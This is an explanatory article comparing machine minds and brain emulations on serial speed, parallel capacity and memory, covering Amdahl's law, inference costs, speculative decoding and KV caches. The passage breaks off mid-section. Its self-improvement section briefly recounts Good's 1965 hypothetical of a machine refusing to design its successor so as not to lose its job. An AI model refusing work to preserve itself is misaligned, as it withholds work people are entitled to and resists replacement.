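# Faster computation and larger memory as routes to machine self-improvement, and whether brain emulations could match them

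## Background: machine minds, brain emulations and their hardware

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Someone, possibly the mind itself, could move it to a faster machine, give it more memory, or rewrite its program to make better use of its current hardware. A human brain can't be changed much in any of these ways. Speed and memory therefore come up in most arguments about whether machine minds could improve themselves past human ability and whether people could keep up by becoming digital minds too.

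The definition comes from *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012). *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, only for computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. The wider sense is more useful here because one can compare the speed and memory of two minds without settling whether either feels anything.

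### Designed minds and copied minds

There are two ways to get a digital mind: build an AI system, or copy a brain.

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are built around language models, which engineers train rather than write by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training shapes how it answers and acts. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sotala notes that the designers of such a system may use any algorithm that does the job, whether or not it is biologically plausible.

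A brain emulation, often called an upload, starts from one particular person. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap on which most later work builds, describes scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. It distinguishes emulation from simulation, and the difference can be stated fairly exactly. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. The brain's state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs follow a rule g, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its internal state also changes by the rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains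 are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track the original forever, and the roadmap requires only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between a language model and a brain emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would have the memory trace itself, or report that there was none.

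It is not yet known how much detail a brain emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions within molecules, and the computing power required rises steeply with the level of detail. Most experts at their 2007 workshop guessed that the necessary level lay between a network of individually firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside them. Emulation is feasible only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is some level below which the fine detail makes no difference to what happens above.

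Building a brain emulation would not require anyone to understand how the brain produces thought. In principle, a complete record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours should be enough. That makes emulation look more achievable, but it also means that the emulation's makers, and the emulated person, might have very little idea how to improve it.

No one has come close to emulating a human brain. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest volume of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

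### The claim that minds do not depend on their material

An emulation could be a mind only if minds are substrate-independent, meaning that the same mind could run on different physical systems that carry out the right processes. The research organisation Carboncopies, in *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?*, compares this to platform-independent code, which programmers can compile and run on many kinds of computer. The phrase "substrate-independent minds" comes from the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who argues that people should try to become such minds.

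The Carboncopies page treats it as close to settled that a computer can do what a brain does, because the brain processes information and a computer can compute whatever is computable. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) shows that this argument rests on three assumptions, each of which can be challenged separately. The brain's relevant dynamics must be computable in principle, the computation must be small enough for hardware that someone could build, and running it must preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. The mainstream view is that the brain is a classical physical system that ordinary numerical methods can simulate, but a minority holds that it exploits quantum effects, or continuous quantities that digital machines cannot fully capture.

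Experts who study the question mostly think digital minds are possible. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 of them in early 2025, and the median probability they gave that a computer could, in principle, have subjective experience was 90%. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously. Comparing speed and memory does not depend on whether computers can have subjective experience. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation could do a person's job and pass for that person among acquaintances without any strong metaphysical assumptions, which are needed only to claim that it is conscious or is the same person. Asking whether an emulation could keep pace with an AI assumes substrate independence for the sake of argument, at least for behaviour.

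### Self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of machine self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

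Good also answered an objection from science fiction, that a machine might refuse to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually, "by acquiring new equipment". Self-improvement in the wide sense includes both a system changing itself and a system building its replacement. Most self-improvement in 2026 is of the second kind, and people are still involved. For example, Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebases, which made human review of that code a new bottleneck.

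Speed and capacity can come from better software, better machines or more machines. Better software gets the same result with fewer operations or less memory. A better machine runs the existing software faster or holds more of it. More machines allow a larger mind or more copies of one. Sotala points out that copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware, whereas a human worker takes two or three decades to raise and train.

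Gains from software and hardware multiply together. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem on which performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The routes also require very different outside resources. A program can be rewritten in an afternoon, while a new chip needs a factory and additional machines need money and electricity.

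### The hardware advantages

A processor is the chip that does a computer's arithmetic, and memory is where the computer keeps the numbers the processor works on. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Poleg calls it "a little act of arithmetic" in *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, meaning one addition or one multiplication. The largest AI training runs in 2025 probably took more than 10^26 FLOPs, according to the expert assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

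The best-known comparison between such hardware and the brain is a list in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it. The hardware half of the list is as follows.

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the elements | Neurons fire at up to about 200 times a second (200 Hz) | A processor ticks about 2 billion times a second (2 GHz) |
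| Speed of internal signals | Up to about 120 metres a second | The speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons; skull size and energy supply limit growth | Warehouse-sized or larger, with more machines attachable by cable |
| Storage | Four or five items in working memory; about a billion bits in long-term memory, on one estimate | A cheap smartphone of 2014 held roughly a hundred times that many bits |
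| Reliability | Noisy elements; tiredness within hours, decay within decades | More reliable elements that do not tire |

Slow neurons limit how many steps the brain can take in sequence. Bostrom estimates that anything it does in under a second uses at most about a hundred sequential steps, so it has to do much of its work in parallel. The brain's size is also limited by the speed of its signals. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a signal travelling at 120 metres a second can cover only 60 centimetres each way, which limits the brain to about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system under the same constraint could fill 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the volume of a dwarf planet. Bostrom warns against directly comparing human working memory with a computer's.

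The other half of the list concerns software. Digital minds are easier to edit and copy, and identical copies can share a goal. Digital minds can also exchange memories as files and acquire new modules for tasks such as programming. Emulations would not have all of these advantages from the start, because swapping memories requires a common storage format, which Bostrom expects first-generation emulations to lack.

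Sotala's classification covers much of the same ground but sorts it by source:

- Hardware advantages are greater serial speed (how quickly a mind takes steps that must follow one another), greater parallel capacity (how much it can do at once) and more memory.
- Self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules and the power to alter one's own motivation, for example to remove boredom.
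- Co-operative advantages come from copying, from shared goals, and from faster exchange of messages and skills.
- Human handicaps are the biases and shortcuts in human reasoning, which an AI might never have and which an upload would bring along and have to edit out.

Sotala acknowledges that the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, that copying depends on having enough hardware to run the copies, and that nearly all the other advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Engineers can design an AI to meet this last condition, whereas no one designed the brain. A commentary on the paper from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) adds that an advantage over humans supports Good's argument only if it is an advantage at designing better minds. Neither Sotala's list nor Bostrom's establishes that by itself.

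### Why "ten million times faster" is not a speed of thought

Estimates of how much faster a machine would think than a brain depend almost entirely on what one counts. A 2 GHz processor ticks ten million times as often as a neuron firing at 200 Hz, and this ratio is often presented as the machine's speed advantage, but it compares only one element with one element. A hundred billion neurons at 200 Hz would produce 2 × 10^13 firings a second, ten thousand times the processor's tick rate. Each firing also acts on other neurons through synapses, of which a neuron has thousands. Counting only a thousand per neuron gives 2 × 10^16 events a second, ten million times the processor's tick rate. This comparison is no fairer than the first, since most neurons fire well below their peak rate and a modern chip does many operations in each tick.

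In 1965, Good thought that computers would probably reach pulse rates a million times the brain's, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel" because the brain does so much at once. Good was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may spend much of its activity on redundancy that a machine with dependable parts would not need.

Amdahl's law limits the speed gained by adding processors. If a fraction f of a program can be divided among n processors, the whole program runs faster by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). If 95% of the work can be divided, a thousand processors give a speed-up of just under 20, and even a million do not reach 20, because the remaining 5% must run step by step. Sotala concludes that increasing computing power by several factors of ten might bring only a modest gain in speed. The extra power could instead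 be used for larger problems or more trains of thought at once.

A processor can compute only as fast as data reaches it, and Poleg identifies this supply of data as the bottleneck in AI hardware. Brain emulations have a similar problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a computer would need about 10^14 FLOP per second and one to two terabytes of memory to run a mouse brain. A single top-end AI chip can do the arithmetic fast enough, but the largest memory they cite for one chip is 288 gigabytes. The emulation would therefore need at least four to seven chips, and the connections between them would become a limit as well.

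Finally, nobody knows how much computation a mind requires. The estimates that Sotala collected in 2012 include 10^11 and 10^14 FLOP per second for a designed AI, and run from 10^18 to 10^25 for an emulation keeping pace with a living brain. On the same computer, a designed AI might therefore think millions of times faster than an emulation. Comparing minds requires the speed-up factor, which is the number of seconds of thinking done per second of clock time, with an ordinary human brain as 1. Even a mind with a factor of 1.1 does more than a month of extra thinking every year.

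## Speed: how fast a machine mind can think, and what sets the rate

A speed-up factor describes how fast one mind follows one train of thought, but figures for computer hardware often describe the total work done by a group of machines. The two can differ greatly. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the cost of running well-known language models at different speeds on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. In one economical arrangement, eight H100s running Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, generate about 3,500 tokens a second in total. That output is shared among 58 simultaneous users, so each receives only 61 tokens a second.

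Here the serial speed is 61 tokens a second and the parallel capacity is 58 streams of text. Engineers call the total of 3,500 tokens a second the throughput. Latency means delay, and the delay users notice most is the wait before the first token. A system can have a high serial speed and still be slow to start. According to *Fastest AI in 2026*, the language model Mercury 2 writes more than 800 tokens a second but takes over two seconds to begin, while chips from the company Groq begin within a tenth of a second but then write more slowly than those of its rival Cerebras.

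A thousand copies of a mind running at normal speed can do a thousand days' work in a day, as can a single mind running a thousand times faster. They do equally well on a thousand unrelated reports. But on a long proof in which every step builds on the one before, most of the copies have nothing to do, while the fast mind gets through nearly three years of connected thought in that day. Sotala expects an advantage in serial speed to be most noticeable in decisions that have to be made quickly, where extra copies help least.

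### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Under Amdahl's law, n processors speed up a job by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the work they can share. Even a small part that must run sequentially therefore severely limits the speedup from using many processors.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and one of those hours is strictly sequential. On 1,024 processors, the other 99 hours shrink to just under six minutes, but the sequential hour still takes an hour. The whole job takes about an hour and six minutes, which is 91 times faster with 1,024 times the hardware. If four of the 100 hours are sequential, the job runs only 24 times faster.

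Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, made the original argument without an equation. For a decade, about 40% of the instructions in working programs had been "housekeeping" to manage data, and this work appeared to be sequential. He thought programmers might halve it but would almost certainly not cut it to a third of its size, which would limit parallel processing to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

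Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied with measurements from Sandia National Laboratories. In three physics programs there, 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was sequential, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of about 110 to 200 times on 1,024 processors. Gustafson's team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times. They enlarged the problem along with the machine, because people with a bigger computer usually want a more detailed simulation in the same time, and only the parallel part of the work grew. If a machine with N processors spends a share s′ of its time on sequential work, a single processor would need N + (1 − N)s′ times as long for the same job. With 1,024 processors and a sequential share of 1%, that is about 1,014 times as long.

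The two laws are consistent. Gustafson's s′ is a share of the large machine's running time, while Amdahl's 1 − f is a share of the time a single processor would take. Many people have confused the two, according to *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*. In the example just given, sequential work takes 1% of the large machine's time but would take about a thousandth of a percent of the single processor's. Putting that smaller share into Amdahl's formula gives 1,014 again.

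The kind of gain Gustafson described would let a mind weigh more options before each decision, but not decide sooner. A brain emulation would also combine parallel and serial work, because a computer could update many neurons at once but would have to finish one moment of brain time before starting the next.

### Why each token takes time

A language model ordinarily has to write sequentially, finishing each token before it starts the next, because every new token depends on the ones before it. Reading is much faster because the whole input is available from the start, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel.

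To produce a token, the chips pass a list of numbers through the model's layers in order, multiplying it by each layer's weights. The weights normally sit in memory chips beside the processor, which has to fetch them again for every token because its own memory is too small to hold them all. Many large models use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for any one token. This design is called a mixture of experts.

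On a single chip, Erdil takes the time per token to be the larger of two quantities:

- pN/B, the time to read the weights, where N is the number of active weights, p is the number of bytes each takes up, and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.
- 2Nb/C, the time to do the arithmetic, where b is the number of users the chip is serving at once and C is its speed in FLOP per second. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight.

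An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second and read 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second. With two bytes per weight, it spends as long on arithmetic as on reading the weights when it serves about 300 users at once. A chip that serves one user therefore leaves its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time, and it could take on hundreds more users without slowing the first. This makes parallel capacity much easier to add than serial speed, at least for short texts. Long texts require the chip to read additional data for each user.

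Adding chips to serve one user faster gives a less than proportional gain, because the chips must spend time exchanging results. Suppose a model has 50 gigabytes of active weights and runs on a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second, roughly the figure for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Reading the weights takes 6.25 milliseconds, so the model produces 160 tokens a second. If the weights are divided among 64 such chips, each chip reads its portion in about 0.1 milliseconds. But each chip then computes only part of every result, and the chips must combine these parts before starting the next multiplication. If a token needs 160 of these exchanges (four in each of 40 layers, say) and each takes 3 microseconds, the exchanges add 0.48 milliseconds. The total is 0.58 milliseconds per token, or about 1,700 tokens a second, which is about 11 times the speed of one chip with 64 times the hardware.

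Adding still more chips would help little. Even if reading took no time, the exchanges between chips would keep the model below 2,100 tokens a second. They limit the speedup like the sequential part of a program in Amdahl's law, but they also take longer as more chips take part.

The assumed 3 microseconds is also optimistic for H100s. Erdil uses timings from Nvidia's communication software to derive a formula that gives about 24 microseconds per exchange for 64 H100s in groups of eight. At that speed, the 64 chips in the example would generate only about 250 tokens a second, 1.6 times as many as one chip. Connection speed matters more here than arithmetic speed, and no signal can travel faster than light.

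Exchanges between chips take longer as chips are added, so each model runs fastest on a certain number of chips, whatever its operator's budget. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, that number is (pN/(L·r·t·B))^(2/3), where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and t the time a signal takes to pass from one chip to its neighbour. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, the calculation gives 26 H100s and a top speed of 234 tokens a second. A single H100 would produce about 24 tokens a second if the model fit in its memory. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the calculation gives 42 chips and 148 tokens a second.

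Larger models have lower top speeds. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model 100 times as large has a tenth of the top speed. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, respectively.

Better chips have raised serial speed surprisingly slowly. In Erdil's fuller calculation, the top speed for Llama 3 70B rises over three successive generations of Nvidia hardware, from 105 tokens a second on the V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. Most of the progress went into reducing the number of chips needed to reach the top speed, which falls from 102 to 24.

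The highest speeds cost far more per token. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the eight-chip arrangement for Llama 3.1 405B costs $1.31 per million tokens. The fastest arrangement Erdil finds reaches 122 tokens a second, twice the speed, but it uses 48 chips to serve a single user and costs about $220 per million tokens, roughly 170 times as much. Intermediate speeds cost less than this, but the cost per token still rises with speed. Chips that serve many users have more data to pass around at every exchange, so an operator who wants speed has to serve fewer users and spread the rent over fewer tokens.

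### Ways round the limit

One remedy is speculative decoding, which uses spare parallel capacity to speed up serial generation. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This takes little longer than generating a single token, because the chips read the large model's weights only once. If the large model gives a drafted token probability P and the small model gave it probability Q, the procedure accepts the token with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a distribution that corrects for the small model's errors. The finished text has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone.

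If each drafted token has a probability α of passing, a draft of γ tokens yields an average of (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens per pass. For α = 0.8 and γ = 5, that is about 3.4 tokens. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting five tokens adds half the time of a full pass, and the text appears about 2.2 times as fast. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 among Llama models, and calculated that a rate of 0.8 roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B for a similar cost per token. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because at a rate of 0.8 the average cannot exceed five tokens per pass.

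Groq and Cerebras instead shorten the time it takes to read the weights. Their chips hold weights in memory on the processor itself, which is far faster to read than separate memory chips but holds much less. Each Groq chip has so little memory that a large model must be split across many of them. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer of silicon, the disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips, so many exchanges that would otherwise pass between chips stay within one.

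The gains are large. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest service, which used graphics processors (GPUs) like Nvidia's, and 23 times as fast as the median, so the median service wrote about 43 tokens a second with the same model. CostBench's *Fastest LLM Inference 2026* puts Cerebras above 2,000 tokens a second on Llama 3.3 70B, more than eight times Erdil's ceiling of 234 for a model of that size on H100s, and Groq at 600 to 840. CostBench is a price-comparison site, and its figures are weaker evidence than a timed test of a named model, but they also show large gains.

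Diffusion language models, such as Mercury 2, start with a blank or scrambled passage and revise all its tokens together over several passes, instead of writing one token at a time. The number of sequential steps depends on how many revisions the passage needs, which does not necessarily increase with its length. Unlike speculative decoding, this method changes what the model computes, so a gain in speed may come with a change in quality.

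The simplest way to get faster output is to use a smaller model. By the square-root rule, a model with a quarter of the weights can generate text twice as fast. Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026) gives two examples. Google's Gemini 3 Flash runs three times as fast as the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model on Cerebras hardware, exceeds 1,200 tokens a second.

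A model's speed depends on its shape as well as its size. In Erdil's approximation, halving the number of layers halves the time per token, while halving the width of each layer cuts it by only 37%. Storing each weight in half as many bytes raises the top speed by only about 26%, because it shortens the reading but leaves the number of exchanges unchanged. Designers can also run two normally sequential parts of a layer in parallel, which can reduce the exchanges per layer from four to two. All these changes except the reduction in bytes require a different model, usually one trained from scratch.

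### Speeds and prices in late 2026

Companies now sell serial speed as a product. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second. This is up to 14 times the speed of the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Only selected customers had access at first.

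OpenAI followed with a version for its next leading model, GPT-6 Astra, on ordinary Nvidia hardware. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it runs at up to eight times the standard rate. Harris works for Nvidia and the figure is a best case, but it suggests that on-chip memory is not the only route to a large gain. Part of the improvement came from the model itself. OpenAI's Philippe Tillet told Nvidia that Astra can write high-performance kernels, the small programs that run a chip's basic operations.

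Smaller speedups are more widely available. OpenAI offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed, according to its *Fast mode* guide. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports the same multiple for Anthropic's leading model, at double the standard price per token. The OpenAI prices below come from the company's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November 2026. The Claude Opus 4.6 prices, which Willison (2026) recorded in February, show what the same speedup cost nine months earlier.

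| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5 times | $30 / $150 | 6 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Fast | up to 2.5 times | $16 / $80 | 2 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Fast | up to 2.5 times | $16 / $80 | 2 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 8 times | $60 / $300 | 6 times |

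OpenAI also sells an Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. It costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. A price that doubles on a fixed date is partly a marketing decision, so these multiples are only a rough guide to what the extra speed costs OpenAI.

The price of a 2.5-fold gain in speed fell from six times the standard price to two times within the year, but buying speed is still more expensive than running more copies. GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast service costs six times as much as its standard service for the same work, and that money would pay for six standard copies to do six times the work. The difference is greater for a mind that runs continuously. At eight times the speed and six times the price per token, an hour of writing costs up to 48 times as much.

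### Comparison with people

Adults read English silently at around 240 words a minute and speak at around 150. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 54 tokens a second is about 40 words a second, ten times typical reading speed and 16 times typical speaking speed. At 750 tokens a second, a model writes about 140 times as fast as a person reads and 225 times as fast as they talk.

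Calling these numbers speed-up factors would assume that a token of text represents the same amount of thinking for a person and a model, and nobody has a unit of thought to check this with. People do much of their thinking without words, and may think for an hour before saying a sentence that takes a second. Language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model uses 20,000 tokens on a problem that a person solves in five minutes. At 54 tokens a second, the model takes just over six minutes, slightly longer than the person. At 750, it takes 27 seconds and is 11 times as fast as the person. A better model might solve the problem in 2,000 tokens, which would make it ten times as fast on the same hardware.

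Another way to compare speeds is to count sequential steps. Bostrom estimates that the brain fits at most about a hundred into a second. For each token, the 50-gigabyte model in the earlier example performs 160 multiplications in sequence, each of a list of numbers by a large table of weights. At 160 tokens a second, it takes about 26,000 steps a second, and on 64 chips with fast connections it takes about 277,000. These rates are a few hundred and a few thousand times the brain's. Both ratios are well below the ten million found by comparing a processor's clock with a neuron, but they are no more trustworthy as measures of the speed of thought, because such a multiplication is a different operation from firing a layer of neurons.

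The fairest test is to time a person and a machine on the same task, to the same standard, though the result will depend on the task as well as on the mind. An AI system that writes software spends part of its time producing tokens and part waiting for programs to run and tests to finish. If writing takes 60% of the time, then by Amdahl's law, writing 14 times faster speeds up the whole task by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.6/14), or about 2.3. Even infinitely fast writing would give only 2.5. OpenAI describes a similar pattern in its own research. It says staff commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, but with the Ultrafast service they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. This gain is much smaller than 14-fold, and the time the experiments take to run will limit further gains.

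## Memory: how much a machine mind can hold, and what it costs

The word "memory" covers four things in an AI system. The model's weights hold the knowledge and skills it gained in training. The context is the text the model can read while it works, including what it has written so far. Outside stores are files and databases that the system can search, copying what it finds into the context. Memory chips are the hardware that holds all three.

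| | How it changes | Nearest human counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Through training; they normally stay fixed afterwards | Long-term knowledge and skills | People go on learning all their lives |
| Context | It grows with every token and usually goes when the session ends | Working memory | Up to a million tokens or so, against four or five items |
| Outside stores | A program adds or edits files | Notebooks and libraries | Many copies of a model can use the same store at once |
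| Memory chips | Someone buys and installs more | Brain tissue | Nobody can add more brain tissue |

A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The comparison with working memory is loose, because the model can still access all of those words at the end, as a person could with the book open.

External storage can be almost any size and is easy to share. In the list that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. However, a copy of a language model would have to find the right file and read it into its context before it could use what another copy had learned.

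### How much the weights hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random data to measure how much the weights can hold (*How much do language models memorize?*). Random data has no general rules to learn, so a model can get better at predicting it only by memorising it. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. When the team used real text, the models memorised until they were full, then began to generalise and memorised less of the particular text.

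An earlier estimate, based on made-up facts, was about 2 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 405 billion weights could hold about 1.5 × 10^12 bits, or 180 gigabytes. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiment had 1.5 billion weights.

### How much a person remembers

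The psychologist Thomas Landauer made the best-known estimate of human memory capacity in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. To allow for guessing, Landauer compared the scores with those of people who had not studied the material. He then divided the information retained by the time spent learning it. People retained close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

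A more recent paper, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), gives a similar picture. It estimates that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. Some of its evidence comes from memory contests, where one record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes (about 5 bits a second) and another memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds (about 18 bits a second). Zheng told Scientific American that a lifetime's learning would fit comfortably on a small thumb drive. At 10 bits a second, a person who forgot nothing would accumulate about 2 gigabytes over 80 years of waking life.

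Estimates from the brain's anatomy are far higher. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for pairs of synapses in rat brains that connected the same two nerve fibres and had therefore received the same signals. The two synapses in a pair typically differed in size by less than a tenth. Because synapses in the tissue varied in size by a factor of 60, this precision allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store 4.7 bits per synapse. The result rests on only 17 pairs, but Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) later found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. Other brain regions may store less. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five sizes, or 2 bits, in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus.

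The human brain has between 10^13 and 10^15 synapses. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* takes the top of this range, assumes 5 to 10 bits per synapse, divides by ten for redundancy, and arrives at about 10^15 bits, roughly a million times Landauer's figure.

Much of the gap arises because Landauer estimated how much people have put into memory, while a synapse count estimates how much the brain might hold. Landauer made this distinction in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). People may learn too slowly ever to fill the space they have. Landauer's tests also left out skills, such as riding a bicycle (Merkle's example), and everything the brain must store to see, walk or understand speech.

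The synapse counts probably also overstate usable memory. New memories disturb the synapses that hold old ones, so a network can hold less than the sum of what its synapses could store separately. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) explains that in some models with realistic limits on synapses, capacity grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Language models have a similar but much smaller gap between storage and usable memory. They can memorise about 3.6 bits of data per weight, while engineers often store each weight in 16 bits.

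By these figures, a large language model can hold about a thousand times as much as Landauer thought a person remembers, and about a thousandth of what the synapse count allows. Landauer's estimate of about a billion bits can't be a full measure of what a mind needs to store, because a model with 280 million weights could hold that much at 3.6 bits per weight, and models of that size are far less capable than people.

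### Why a long context slows a model down

Language models use a process called attention to draw on earlier text. For every token in the context, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value carries the information it passes on. To write a new token, the model compares it with all the earlier keys and blends the values, giving more weight to closer matches. The system stores the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, because recomputing them for every new token would take far too long.

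Suppose a model has 80 layers, each layer has 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values), and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. If each number takes one byte, each token of context needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes, or about 0.16 megabytes. A token is about four letters of text, so the cache is about 40,000 times as large as the text it represents. A million tokens need about 164 gigabytes.

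With ordinary attention, the chips must read all of this for every new token. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second needs about 20 milliseconds. If it must also read 50 gigabytes of active weights for each token, a full context would slow the model from 160 tokens a second to about 37.

Long contexts also reduce the number of users a chip can serve at once. The chip can read the weights once for many users, but it must store a separate context for each. A chip with 288 gigabytes of memory has 238 left after loading those 50 gigabytes of weights, which is enough for one context of a million tokens or about 145 contexts of 10,000.

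One remedy is sparse attention, in which the model reads only part of the cache for each new token. In a simple version, most layers read only the last few thousand tokens. More selective versions first score every earlier token using a small summary of its key, then read the full entries for the highest-scoring ones. If the model reads 2,048 entries out of a million, it reads about a third of a gigabyte instead of 164. Scoring still takes some time, and the model may skip a token that mattered. The full cache still takes up 164 gigabytes unless the system deletes old entries.

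The other remedy is to compress the cache, which saves both space and reading time. The cache shrinks by half if each number takes four bits instead of eight. Designers can also train a model to keep one short list of numbers per layer, from which it can reconstruct approximate keys and values. In the example, each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. Replacing them with 512 four-bit numbers would shrink the million-token cache from 164 gigabytes to about 20, and cut the time to read it from 20 milliseconds to under 3. Compression loses some detail, and rebuilding the keys and values takes extra arithmetic, but this can be worthwhile because the arithmetic units are often idle while the chip waits for data.

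### How well models use a long context

Models find facts in long texts much better than they follow events or learn from examples in them. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on 12 tasks with inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one task, the text describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and a long series of swaps. The model must then locate the balls on one table, which a patient person with a pencil could do perfectly, however long the series.

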